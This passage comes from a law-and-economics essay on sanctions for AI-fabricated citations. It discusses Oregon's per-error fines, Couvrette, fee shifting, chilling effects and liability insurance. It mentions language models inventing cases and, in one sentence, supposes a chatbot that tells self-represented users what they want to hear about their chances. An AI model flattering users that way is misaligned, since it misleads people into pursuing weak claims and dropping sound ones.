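Oregon's Court of Appeals has come closest to a fixed charge for errors. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) set the sanction at $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation or statement of law. The brief contained two invented cases and one invented statement of law, so the lawyer owed the court $2,000. Lagesen reasoned that a lawyer who signs a brief based on nonexistent law has given the court a false certification, which means almost any fabrication can trigger the sanction. Lagesen based the amounts on other courts' sanctions, not on an estimate of the loss, and set them for what seemed to be a first offense.

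Fining lawyers for each fake citation gives them a reason to check every one. Under a flat fine, a lawyer who suspects that one fake will slip through gains little by checking the rest. If checking that a citation exists takes two minutes, it costs $16 at the hourly rate in *Fang*. At the 6.57% rate of invented citations that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1, the expected fine for an unchecked citation is $33 if courts catch every fake. Checking is therefore worthwhile unless courts catch fewer than about half of the fakes.

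Oregon's fines look low for a whole brief. The $2,000 fine in *Ringo* would not justify the $150 check even if every faulty brief led to a fine. When *q* is 10%, the fine would have to reach $33,333 to justify the check, which would take 67 invented cases in one brief.

The court has also been unwilling to apply its per-error fines in full when they add up to a large sum. In *Doiban*, it considered a brief with at least 15 invented cases and nine invented quotations, for which the minimum fine came to $16,500. It fined the lawyer $10,000. According to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), the judges cited his detailed explanation, his new office procedures and his having responded to them before *Ringo* came out. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors* adds that he had serious health problems. These are understandable reasons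 for leniency, but if lawyers came to expect a $10,000 ceiling, any fabrications beyond ten invented cases and five invented quotations would add nothing to the expected fine.

Some fines are much smaller. In May 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals (2026) fined a plaintiff, who seems to have written her own brief, a total of $500 for several fabricated cases. In June, the state's supreme court fined a filer $500 for a document with arguments that nobody could verify in Oregon case law, and let the filer resubmit it, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). In another case, the supreme court dismissed the whole petition. Oregon's set amounts are a starting point, and judges can go far above or below them.

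In *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), the same court ordered a fee award instead of a fine. Six of the nine cases cited in the opening brief did not contain the quotations or plausibly support the propositions attributed to them. The opponent's lawyer and her assistant had spent about 23 hours responding, and the court awarded their full bill of $8,044.25. Most of that time went into an answering brief, which the opponent would have had to write anyway. But that work was wasted because the court had struck the faulty brief and allowed a new one, which the opponent would also have to answer.

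At $1,000 for each of the six cases, the total under the list would have been $6,000, close to the actual bill. The lawyers paid only for the opponent's loss. The court acknowledged that the fabrications had also taken up the court's time, but decided against adding a fine.

### A fine plus fees in *Couvrette*

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in federal court in Oregon over a winery. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer who worked for free, represented her with Timothy Murphy, the local lawyer whom the court's rules required. Between January and May 2025, the plaintiffs filed three briefs that cited two, seven and six nonexistent cases, respectively. In April, a month before the plaintiffs filed the third brief, the defendants pointed out the fake citations in the first two.

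Judge Mark Clarke adopted Oregon's prices nine days after *Ringo* and then added the defendants' legal fees:

| Part of the bill | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 15 × $500 | $7,500 |
| Invented quotations | 8 × $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Defendants' fees owed by Brigandi | 85% of $94,704.38 | $80,498.72 |
| Defendants' fees owed by Murphy | 15% of $94,704.38 | $14,205.66 |
| Total | | $110,204.38 |

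Clarke did not charge for three more quotations attributed to invented cases. Murphy had not written or signed the briefs, but he owed his share because he had left the work entirely to Brigandi.

Clarke explained that a price list alone might not deter lawyers, because "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." A lawyer might decide that $500 per fake is a fair price for handing the research to a chatbot. This is a good objection to $500, but not to fixed prices in general. If the price equaled the loss divided by *q*, lawyers who treated it as a cost of doing business would still take the whole loss into account, which is the rule's purpose.

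The total was the largest monetary penalty for any American entry in Charlotin's database in October 2026, by Vaquill AI's reading, but it applied almost no multiple to the opponents' fees, since the $15,500 fine added only 16%. Even ignoring the court's time, the payment would make lawyers bear the full expected loss only if about 86% of such conduct led to a similar order. If the court spent as much time as the defense, as Judge Moorer estimated in the Eaton case, the two lawyers owed about 58% of the loss even in the case where they were caught.

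Those fees were high partly because the dispute continued after the defendants objected. They gave Brigandi a draft of their sanctions motion on 7 May. *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties* (Thiele, 2026) quotes him refusing to agree to sanctions and saying he would file a notice of corrections if they went ahead. The corrected briefs deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported, which Clarke called an attempted "coverup". Under the Oregon price list, the penalty would have been the same $15,500 if Brigandi had confessed in April, provided the later briefs had contained the same errors. The fees grew with each round of argument, so fee shifting gives a lawyer who has been caught a reason to settle the matter quickly.

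Clarke also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. He could not fine Couvrette herself, because Rule 11 bars monetary sanctions against a represented client for unsupported legal arguments. But the defendants had evidence that she probably used AI to draft the briefs, and neither she nor Brigandi disputed it. The court in *Honl* refused to dismiss, because nothing suggested that the client had played a part.

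Dismissal can penalize a client whom a fine cannot reach, but the client loses whatever the claim was worth, regardless of how much loss the fake citations caused. A client with a strong case could lose a large sum over a few fake citations, while one with a hopeless case would lose almost nothing.

### When the opponent doesn't notice

Opponents can reduce the loss from fake citations by spotting them early, and some courts now make payment depend on whether they do. In *Noland*, the appeals court found the appeal frivolous and fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000, payable to the court. It still denied the opponents' request for fees because they had not alerted it to the fabrications. Awarding them nothing is partly reasonable as an estimate of their loss, since lawyers who never notice a fake citation spend no time investigating it. But they may still have spent hours answering arguments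 that depended on it.

Other judges have criticized inattentive opponents without penalizing them financially. In Hennepin County District Court's *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a lawyer said he had not checked the other side's citations because he thought he had the winning argument. The judge called this troubling but not sanctionable, and said both sides must do a basic check of the cases the other cites. A federal appeals court in Chicago wrote in March 2026 that an opponent's failure to catch an imaginary quotation "gives us pause".

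ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a client who lost an argument on appeal because of his own lawyer's mistake. The client, a California man, had sued his former partner for shared custody of their dog. Her lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. His lawyer didn't notice they were fake and copied them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. On appeal, the man argued that the judge had relied on invented law. The appeals court held that he had given up that argument because his own lawyer had put the cases before the judge.

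Similarly, in accident law, a victim's own carelessness can reduce or bar compensation. This rule is meant to keep victims careful, because people who expect full repayment have little reason to limit a loss. But a duty to check the other side's citations applies to every brief, including the many with no errors. Suppose each check costs $100, and catching the errors early cuts the loss from a faulty brief from $10,000 to $4,000. If filers don't check their own briefs and 5% are faulty, the opponent's check saves $300 on average. If filers do check and only 0.5% are faulty, it saves $30, so the duty is no longer worth its cost.

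Another drawback of denying fees is that the filer pays less because the opponent was inattentive. The court could instead charge the filer the same amount and keep the money. *Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) shows that what a wrongdoer pays need not equal what the victim receives. Under the current Rule 11, though, judges can order payment of an opponent's fees only to the opponent.

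### Paying the people who find errors

A higher *q* is a good substitute for a large multiple. If rewards for opponents raised *q* from 10% to 30%, the payment needed to cover the whole loss would fall from $100,000 to about $33,333. Nobody seems to have measured whether rewards have this effect, but opponents clearly leave many fakes for judges to find. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the judge had found false citations and was drafting an order about them before the other side's response arrived, and that response flagged one false quotation.

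Several courts have awarded fees to opponents who point out errors. Barago reports that a federal court in Arizona ordered the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms to cover the defendant's fees for identifying the fabrications and seeking sanctions over them. A California federal court allowed fees for work on citation errors after the plaintiff had filed its main response. But in both cases, the opponent recovers only the cost of a successful search. If a search costs $100 and 5% of briefs are faulty, an opponent would need $2,000 per find to break even on searching every brief, or $20,000 if only 0.5% are faulty.

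Reimbursing opponents for their hours can also encourage them to spend too many. A phone call to the other lawyer might fix a false citation in a day, but a long motion produces a larger bill. Disputes don't have to be expensive. In *Honl*, where the lawyer admitted using AI and did not contest the fees, only about 3.5 of the 23 hours went into the argument over fabrications and the amended brief. But in the 1980s many judges thought that half or more of the requests for sanctions were groundless, which is a reason for caution.

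A fixed reward would avoid paying for extra hours. Courts could send Oregon's $500 or $1,000 to whoever first reports a nonexistent case or quotation, which would also give something to people without lawyers. They could exclude disagreements about what a real case means, because those are the hardest to settle. But the reward might tempt people to run every brief through AI software and report whatever it flags. Roughly six in ten flags from the best system that Liu and colleagues tested were wrong, so unchecked accusations could waste as much time as the fakes do. Charging the same $500 for a false report would give accusers a reason to look up the case first.

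## Avoiding the deterrence of sound claims and careful AI use

A charge for false reports would make some people not report actual fakes, because they could not be certain they were right. Making people pay for submitting fabricated citations can similarly lead them to drop sound claims, or to stop using AI even though they check its output.

### How a penalty affects careful people

A careful filer can still end up paying. The check may miss a fabrication, or a judge may mistake a defensible reading of a real case for a misrepresentation. Suppose this happens to 2% of people who check their filings. Two such people each have a 60% chance of winning, one with a $3,000 claim against a landlord and the other with a $100,000 claim against an employer. Ignoring other costs, their claims are worth:

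| Payment if the court imposes a penalty | $3,000 claim | $100,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $60,000 |
| $10,000 | $1,600 | $59,800 |
| $100,000 | −$200 | $58,000 |

In the earlier example, a $100,000 payment made up for errors nobody found. The same payment would deter the small claim here but hardly affect the large one, even though the two claims are equally sound.

Most people also dislike risk, so they would pay more than the average loss to avoid a possible penalty. Someone with $20,000 in savings and a 2% chance of losing $19,000 faces an average loss of $380. In a common economic model, in which every halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, this person would pay about $1,160 to avoid the risk. A firm with $2 million would pay only about $382 to avoid the same risk. People can also fear a penalty more than the actual risk warrants, as lawyers who turned clients away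 under the strict version of Rule 11 seem to have done.

Penalizing careful filers by mistake also weakens the incentive to check. If careless filers have a 5% chance of paying and careful ones a 2% chance, checking reduces the risk by three percentage points, instead of the five it would if careful filers never paid.

Law firms that check their work have little reason to give up AI. A firm that saves two hours of drafting at $480 an hour and spends $150 on the check is still $810 ahead. In the earlier example, the $100,000 payment cost a careful firm only $50 per brief on average. Cost shifting is most likely to deter people with small claims and modest savings, many of whom have no lawyer.

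### British employment tribunals start charging

The clearest evidence of deterrence comes from employment tribunal fees, which had nothing to do with errors. Until July 2013, workers in Great Britain could bring a claim to an employment tribunal for free. The government then introduced fees of £390 for simple claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for complex ones, such as unfair dismissal. It mainly wanted users to bear more of the tribunals' cost, but it also hoped to discourage weak claims and encourage early settlement. Lord Reed described the effects of the fees in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), a UK Supreme Court case brought by a trade union.

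The number of claims fell by between 66% and 70% and stayed low. The government's own review estimated that a better economy would have reduced claims by individuals by only about 8%. Before introducing the fees, officials assumed that each £100 in fees would reduce demand by between 1% and 5%, which implies a fall of at most about 20% for simple claims. But simple claims fell more than complex ones, so they must have fallen by about two-thirds or more.

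With the fees in place, the share of successful claims was consistently lower than in the nine months before, and the share of unsuccessful ones was higher. If the fees had mainly kept out weak claims, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often. The government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases went ahead.

A flat fee screens claims by their size as well as their strength. Tribunals normally ordered a losing employer to refund the fee, but many employers never paid. In an earlier government study, only 49% of winners had received their full award even after trying to enforce it, and 35% had received nothing. To simplify, suppose half of winners collect everything, including the fee, and half collect nothing:

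| Claim | Chance of winning | Fee | Value without the fee | Value with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 80% | £390 | £200 | −£34 |
| £20,000 | 20% | £1,200 | £2,000 | £920 |

The fee deters the strong claim but not the weak one. Awards changed as we would expect from this example. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims led to awards below £3,000. By 2015/16, only 8% did, and the median award had risen from £4,831 to £13,760.

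Other changes may have contributed to the lower success rate. More people were taking their disputes to Acas, the public conciliation service, and some strong claims may have settled there before anyone filed. But the fees do not seem to have encouraged settlement once a claim was under way. Acas settled 33% of tribunal claims in the year before the fees, 8% in 2014/15 and 31% in 2015/16. Some commentators thought employers were waiting to see whether workers would pay the fee before negotiating.

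The court held the fees unlawful because they effectively prevented some people from getting justice. It reasoned in part that a fee can do this even to people who can afford it, if it makes a claim pointless to pursue. The court also criticized the government for ignoring how other people benefit when workers enforce their rights. The government stopped charging the fees and promised refunds, which UNISON put at more than £27 million, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell.

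A penalty for fabrications should deter far fewer sound claims than these fees did, because careful people will rarely have to pay it. For someone with a 2% chance of a penalty, the penalty would have to be £19,500 to cost as much on average as the £390 fee. The tribunal evidence is much stronger against recovering the volume loss through a flat fee on every AI-assisted filing. Courts that want to charge for every such filing could at least link the fee to the amount at stake, as England's county courts did for small claims, where fees started at £50 for claims of up to £300.

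### American prisoners after 1996

The US Congress passed the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 to reduce weak lawsuits by prisoners. Prisoners too poor to pay the filing fee, then $150, now had to pay it in instalments. They also had to complete their prison's complaint procedure before suing, and those with three dismissed cases usually had to pay the whole fee in advance. The law also limited what prisoners' lawyers could earn.

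Schlanger (2021), in *Prison and Jail Civil Rights/Conditions Cases*, gives the number of filings and the share of judgments in which the prisoner had some success, counting settlements and voluntary dismissals, which are often settlements too. The last column multiplies that share by the year's number of judgments, which was somewhat lower than the number of filings:

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Judgments with some success | Approximate number of successes |
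|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 28,544 | 16.8% | 4,500 |
| 1995 | 39,053 | 13.8% | 5,400 |
| 2005 | 22,484 | 9.1% | 1,900 |
| 2020 | 26,162 | 12.8% | 3,200 |

Filings fell by a third between 1995 and 1997, even though the number of prisoners grew. Between 1995 and 2005, successful cases fell by about 65% and unsuccessful ones by about 44%. A law that kept out mainly weak cases would have reduced unsuccessful cases more than successful ones.

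This is weaker evidence than the British figures because the law also made cases harder to win. Courts dismissed cases if a prisoner had made a mistake in the complaint procedure, and fewer prisoners had lawyers. The success rate had also been falling since 1992. Schlanger (2015), in *Trends in Prisoner Litigation, as the PLRA Enters Adulthood*, still thought it nearly certain that the law had caused some of the decline. By 2014 the success rate had recovered to 14.7%, slightly above its 1995 level, so the law's effect on the mix of cases may have changed over time.

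Schlanger (2003) explains why the fee could not reliably select good cases. If a guard deliberately breaks a prisoner's radio, the claim may be obviously sound but worth less than the $150 fee. With larger claims, a fee can screen out weak cases only if people know roughly how likely they are to win, and prisoners without lawyers seldom do.

Self-represented people outside prison have the same difficulty. If a chatbot gave them an honest estimate of their chances, charges would discourage more weak claims and fewer sound ones. A chatbot that told users what they wanted to hear would have the opposite effect.

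### When suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

Liability can also deter companies that supply a useful product. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons began to notice that its implants were breaking up, and the company went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and earned only a few thousand dollars from those sales. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

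DuPont and other large companies stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, estimate that patenting of implants fell by 36% after 1990 compared with other medical devices. The estimate excludes jaw and breast implants, which had safety problems of their own, so the decline affected products such as heart valves that played no part in the original lawsuits.

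Patients' fear of implants might have caused the decline instead, but that should have affected foreign firms too. American firms' implant patenting fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to suppliers outside the United States. A later version of the study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), again reports a large negative effect.

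In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. This fits the idea that liability had caused the decline, although Galasso and Luo present that part of their analysis only as an illustration. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of fewer faulty implants.

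The case is not typical of how liability affects innovation. Galasso and Luo found only two large earlier studies, one of them their own, and both linked greater liability to more research or patenting, perhaps because companies invest in safer products. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* looked at lawsuits over medical devices more broadly. Companies, including those that had not been sued, introduced fewer new products in the categories that had lawsuits but not in other categories, and their patenting did not slow. The damage in the 1990s seems to have spread so widely because many kinds of implants depended on the same suppliers.

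### Would AI developers withdraw?

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI. They expect large suppliers to withdraw from a use when its harms are hard to predict and many of the firms they supply are small enough to go bankrupt if sued. A company that sells small legal-software firms access to a general-purpose model could be in this position.

A developer may also earn little from a user who causes a large loss. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and files one unchecked brief each month. With the figures used earlier, each brief costs others $500 on average, or $250 if the developer adds a database search. A developer that owed the full loss would lose money on this subscriber, so it would have to charge much more or refuse to draft court papers. Refusing would be efficient if the brief were worth less than the loss it caused. But a sound claim could be worth far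 more than $250 to someone who cannot afford the higher price.

Developers also differ from DuPont because a language model writes the false citation itself, and its developer can make such errors rarer. DuPont did not design the implants, and nobody showed that its plastic was itself defective. An exemption for developers like the one from 1998 would therefore remove a useful incentive to reduce errors. Such an exemption makes more sense for a company that supplies a model for someone else's legal product than for one that sells the legal product itself.

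The amounts at stake are also easier to predict. A fabricated citation typically wastes some hours of a lawyer's time, whereas a failed implant can injure a patient for life. If lawmakers did make developers pay, developers could build a fixed sum per proven fabrication into their prices more easily than the threat of lawsuits in dozens of states. A fixed sum would also avoid much of the legal expense that drove DuPont away even though it kept winning its cases.

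Users would have more alternatives than implant makers did, because many companies offer language models and some models are free to download. AI drafting would therefore continue if a few companies withdrew, but the most cautious developers might leave first.

### How much does AI help people without lawyers?

The more people gain from using AI, the more harm a chilling effect would do. For many self-represented people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no legal help. In Britain, legal aid generally doesn't cover employment disputes, and Lord Reed pointed out that workers without legal experience have trouble judging whether a claim will succeed.

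Evidence on case outcomes is limited. Shah and Levy found a rise in settlements, which suggests that AI may be helping more people get something from the courts without making any one person more likely to succeed. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints that looked AI-written failed more often than others.

Neither study shows how the same person would have fared without AI. To find out, researchers could use a lottery to give some self-represented people a good legal drafting tool and compare their results with everyone else's. They would also need to count people who decided not to sue after using the tool, since avoiding a hopeless lawsuit is also a benefit. Nobody seems to have run a test like this on court results.

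A rule that only makes people look up their citations should preserve most of whatever benefit exists, but one that scares people away from using AI or going to court could destroy all of it. Protecting careful filers from penalties is therefore worth some loss of deterrence, though how much is lost depends on the kind of protection.

### Safe harbors and caps

A safe harbor like the 21-day period in Rule 11 suits people who did not know that a chatbot can invent a case. But filers who can always withdraw a fake case without penalty have little reason to look for one before filing, because they can leave that work to the other side.

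A narrower safe harbor would cancel the fine but still require filers to repay their opponent for the hours spent. In an earlier example, catching the errors early cut the loss from $10,000 to $4,000. If opponents caught every faulty brief and filers repaid $4,000, the $150 check would save a filer $180 on average, so it would still be worthwhile unless more than a sixth of faulty briefs went unnoticed. Courts could reserve free correction for people who report a fake before anyone else does.

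A cap on the total payment limits how much a party can lose, which seemed to matter a great deal to companies deciding whether to sue in England's intellectual property court, where costs are capped. But a cap weakens deterrence when courts miss many errors. Under strict liability, the $150 check is worthwhile only if the expected payment per faulty brief is at least $3,333. With a $10,000 cap, at least a third of faulty briefs would have to lead to the maximum payment. With a $5,000 cap, at least two-thirds would. A low cap therefore works best alongside rewards for finding fabrications.

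A filer who has reached the cap pays nothing more for continuing to waste other people's time. The cap should therefore cover only an honest first mistake, and end if the filer refuses to correct it.

### One-way shifting

Under *one-way shifting*, only one side can normally recover its legal costs. In American civil rights cases, a winning plaintiff usually recovers fees from the defendant, but a winning defendant recovers them only if the suit was frivolous or groundless. England has similarly protected people with injury claims since 2013, with exceptions such as dishonest claims.

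In the earlier example, a claim with a 40% chance of winning $100,000 and $30,000 in costs was worth $10,000 under the American rule and −$8,000 under the English rule. Under one-way shifting, where only a winning plaintiff can recover costs, it is worth $22,000. But the AI-drafted claim with a 5% chance and $1,000 in costs is then worth $4,050, slightly more than under the American rule. One-way shifting protects people with sound claims but does not discourage very weak ones, and defendants bear the cost.

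Courts could use one-way shifting for the result of the case and still make either side pay for its own fabrications. A plaintiff who lost after checking every citation would owe nothing, while one who cited invented cases would owe for the hours the other side spent on them. British employment tribunals had a similar rule before the government introduced fees, and generally ordered a side to pay costs only if it had behaved unreasonably. The government could have relied more on that power instead of charging everyone. Excusing plaintiffs from paying for their fabrications would be harder to justify, because a plaintiff's fake case takes as long to look up as a defendant's.

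### Penalties scaled to means

Germany and Finland set many criminal fines as a number of days' income. If a court fined filers ten days' income for a fabrication, someone earning $100 a day would owe $1,000 and a lawyer earning $800 a day would owe $8,000.

A smaller fine can still lead a poorer person to check citations, because the time spent checking costs that person less in lost wages. If checking the citations in a brief takes two hours, it costs someone who earns $12.50 an hour $25. If checking lowers the chance of a fabrication by 4.5 percentage points, and every fabrication leads to a $1,000 fine, it saves $45 in fines on average. The main drawback of setting smaller fines for poorer people is that the money may cover only a small part of the opponent's loss.

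Courts also have to find out what people earn and own, and the British tribunals did this badly. The government had predicted that about 77% of claimants would qualify for at least a partial fee reduction based on their income and savings, but by 2016 only about 29% received one. A worker with £3,000 in savings, including a partner's, had to pay the full fee whatever their income. American courts could avoid a new test by automatically reducing fines for people whose filing fee they had already waived. That would help the poorest, but not those who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

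### A defense for people who checked

A defense for filers who checked their work is a form of negligence rule, and it would be most useful if courts announced in advance what counts as a check. They could require filers to find every cited case in a public database, compare every quotation with the original and keep a record of both steps. Self-represented people would then know what to do, and judges would be less likely to misjudge how careful a filer had been.

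Some filers will do only what is on a fixed list. They might confirm that a case exists without checking whether it supports their argument. A dishonest filer could also have a chatbot write a false record of the search, so judges would occasionally need to test a record.

The defense also determines who bears the loss from fabrications that a proper check misses, which averaged $50 per brief in the worked example. If the defense cancels both the fine and the duty to repay the opponent, the opponent and the court bear that loss. If it cancels only the fine, a careful filer could still, in rare cases, face a $10,000 bill, more than three times what the tenant with the $3,000 claim hoped to win.

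## Allowing for insurance

A careful filer could insure against that rare bill. In the worked example, where one in ten faulty briefs leads to a $100,000 order, insurance could cost a careful, strictly liable firm $50 per brief plus the insurer's expenses. Large payments would then deter fewer careful people.

But insurance can also create *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* recounts that people in the early nineteenth century would have thought liability insurance immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it. By 1990, insurers were making more than 90% of the payments in American accident and injury claims. Anyone who designs a rule to make deployers pay therefore has to consider what happens if an insurer pays instead.

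### What insurance does to the check

Without insurance, the firm in the example expects to pay $500 per unchecked brief and $50 per checked one, so the $150 check saves it $450. With a policy that pays every order in full, the check saves the firm only what the insurer takes off the premium:

| Insurance | What the check saves the firm per brief | Does the firm check? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $450 | Yes |
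| Full cover, same premium for everyone | $0 | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects a fifth of the difference | $90 | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects a third of the difference | $150 | Just |
| Full cover, premium reflects the whole difference | $450 | Yes |
| Same premium for everyone, firm bears the first $10,000 | $45 | No |
| Same premium for everyone, firm bears the first $40,000 | $180 | Yes |

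The last two rows show the effect of a *deductible*, the part of each payment that the policyholder bears. If the premium doesn't depend on checking, the deductible has to be at least $33,333 to keep the firm checking. An insurer can also combine the two methods. With a $10,000 deductible, the premium has to reflect only about 26% of the remaining difference.

A premium that doesn't depend on whether the firm checks its briefs is also a bad deal for the firm. Once the firm stops checking, the insurer expects to pay $500 per brief and must charge at least that much. If the firm could prove that it checked, it would pay $50 for insurance and $150 for the check, or $200 in total. Insurers and their customers therefore both gain from terms that keep customers checking their work.

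If the insurer cannot observe how careful customers are, they may prefer a policy that covers only part of the loss. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. Full cover would cost $10,000, because the customer would skip the precaution. A policy that paid only $60,000 would cost $4,200, and the customer would take the precaution to reduce the risk of having to pay the other $40,000.

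In theory, moral hazard is a smaller problem under negligence, since nobody would pay $500 per brief to insure against the consequences of skipping a $150 check. People still buy insurance because courts make mistakes and employees have lapses. For example, a law firm can tell its lawyers to look up every citation, but it can't watch them do it.

### How an insurer can tell who checks

The cheapest evidence of care is a firm's record of past claims, but it is informative only for firms that file many briefs. A firm that files 200 unchecked briefs a year would receive about one order to pay each year, compared with one a decade if it checked them. A firm that files ten a year would receive one about every 20 years if it didn't check them and every 200 years if it did. An insurer could therefore learn very little about solo lawyers and small firms from their claims records.

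An insurer can also audit court filings, which are generally public, without waiting for a judge to notice an error. If it looked up the citations in 60 briefs from a firm that never checked them, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one brief with a fabrication. For a firm that checked, the chance would be 26%. With only ten briefs, the insurer would find no fabrications 60% of the time even if the firm never checked. Checking would reduce a small firm's expected payments by at most $4,500 a year, so auditing small firms is worthwhile only if software makes it cheap.

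Insurers could also make cover conditional on care, for example by paying only if the firm had kept a record of looking up each citation. Shavell points out that such a condition preserves the incentive to take care even if the insurer investigates only after a claim.

### Do insurers make people more careful?

These tools might only restore the care that insurance took away. A more ambitious claim is that people can end up more careful with insurance than without it. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can do some of the work of regulators. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they write that government regulators generally have no information advantage and are not paid for performance. Insurers, by contrast, lose money when they misjudge a risk.

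Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers have a *net regulatory effect*, meaning that their efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard they create. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund the research.) People must first be taking too little care for reasons that an insurer could correct, such as overconfidence or a lack of money. The insurer must then have the means and the motive to correct them. Several of Trout's conditions are a poor fit for court filings:

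| Condition that favors a net reduction in harm | Court filings drafted with AI |
|---|---|
| People take too little care for reasons an insurer can correct | Partly: some lawyers are overconfident, but an insurer gains nothing by preventing errors that nobody finds |
| A few large policyholders | No: most of the lawyers in known cases are in solo or small firms |
| Very large losses | No: usually thousands of dollars |
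| Clear and strict liability | Mostly for invented cases, less so for misdescribed real ones |
| An insurer that specializes, or that its policyholders own | Sometimes: some large American law firms insure each other |

By these criteria, we should not expect insurers to do much about fabricated citations. Trout would require insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few leading AI developers, and expects little benefit from a requirement covering many deployers and small errors. Even those developers may struggle to find enough cover. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic warned prospective investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover.

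Trout also discusses objections from two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They regard a deductible as an absence of insurance, not as a way for insurers to reduce harm. They also argue that competition discourages insurers from spending on prevention, because if one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium. But they accept that specialized insurers can be effective.

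Insurers can also reduce what they pay without reducing harm. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking, hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. An insurer of law firms might similarly find it cheaper to teach lawyers to withdraw a brief within the 21 days Rule 11 allows after a challenge than to make them check briefs before filing.

### Evidence from cars and fuel tanks

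Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, looked for moral hazard among American drivers between 1970 and 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. They used the timing of the laws to estimate how being insured changes the driving of people who would not otherwise have bought insurance. They found that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers.

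This is a large effect for people whose own lives are at risk, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figure suggests. If the figure were right, the laws should have increased deaths by nearly 5%, but when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear change. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured began to drive more carefully, which would have offset some of the harm. This explanation is plausible, but nobody observed the change in driving.

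Closer observation by insurers seems to help. Trout cites a more recent American study in which drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so others might respond differently.

The evidence from fuel tanks is more encouraging. Federal rules from the late 1980s required gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan and some neighboring states set up public funds to cover the cleanup, and charged stations the same price however likely their tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund by raising its gasoline tax. Michigan closed its fund, so station owners had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks.

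*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that the share of tanks that leaked in Michigan then fell by more than 20% relative to nearby states that kept their funds. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup. Private insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

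The study is good evidence that people take more care when their premiums reflect it. Because it compared two kinds of insurance, it doesn't show that station owners were more careful than they would have been with none. Many of the stations were small businesses, so insurers can sometimes reduce harm even when their customers are small. It probably helped that an insurer can easily verify what a tank is made of. To verify that a lawyer checks citations, an insurer would need records of the checks or a cheap way to audit briefs.

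### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Many American insurers have so far responded to AI by preparing to exclude it from their policies. Businesses commonly buy commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording for insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard wording that removes AI from this cover. One such form, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from a company's cover for its products and finished work. Another form removes defamation and similar harms, and the broadest removes all of these from a general liability policy.

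Insurers can choose whether to use these forms. In July, a Verisk vice president who had helped write them did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Two months later, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that they were widely used.

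The ISO exclusions could matter a great deal to a company whose chatbot defames someone or gives dangerous instructions. They make little difference for fabricated citations, because general liability policies normally don't cover purely financial losses such as an opponent's legal fees.

Exclusions in professional liability policies matter more to law firms. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that cover professional errors. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion applies even when a policyholder fails to identify content that someone else produced with AI. A lawyer who never used AI but copied an opponent's fake citation into a proposed order might therefore have no cover. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another policy that excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use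 of generative AI, but says such terms may be negotiable.

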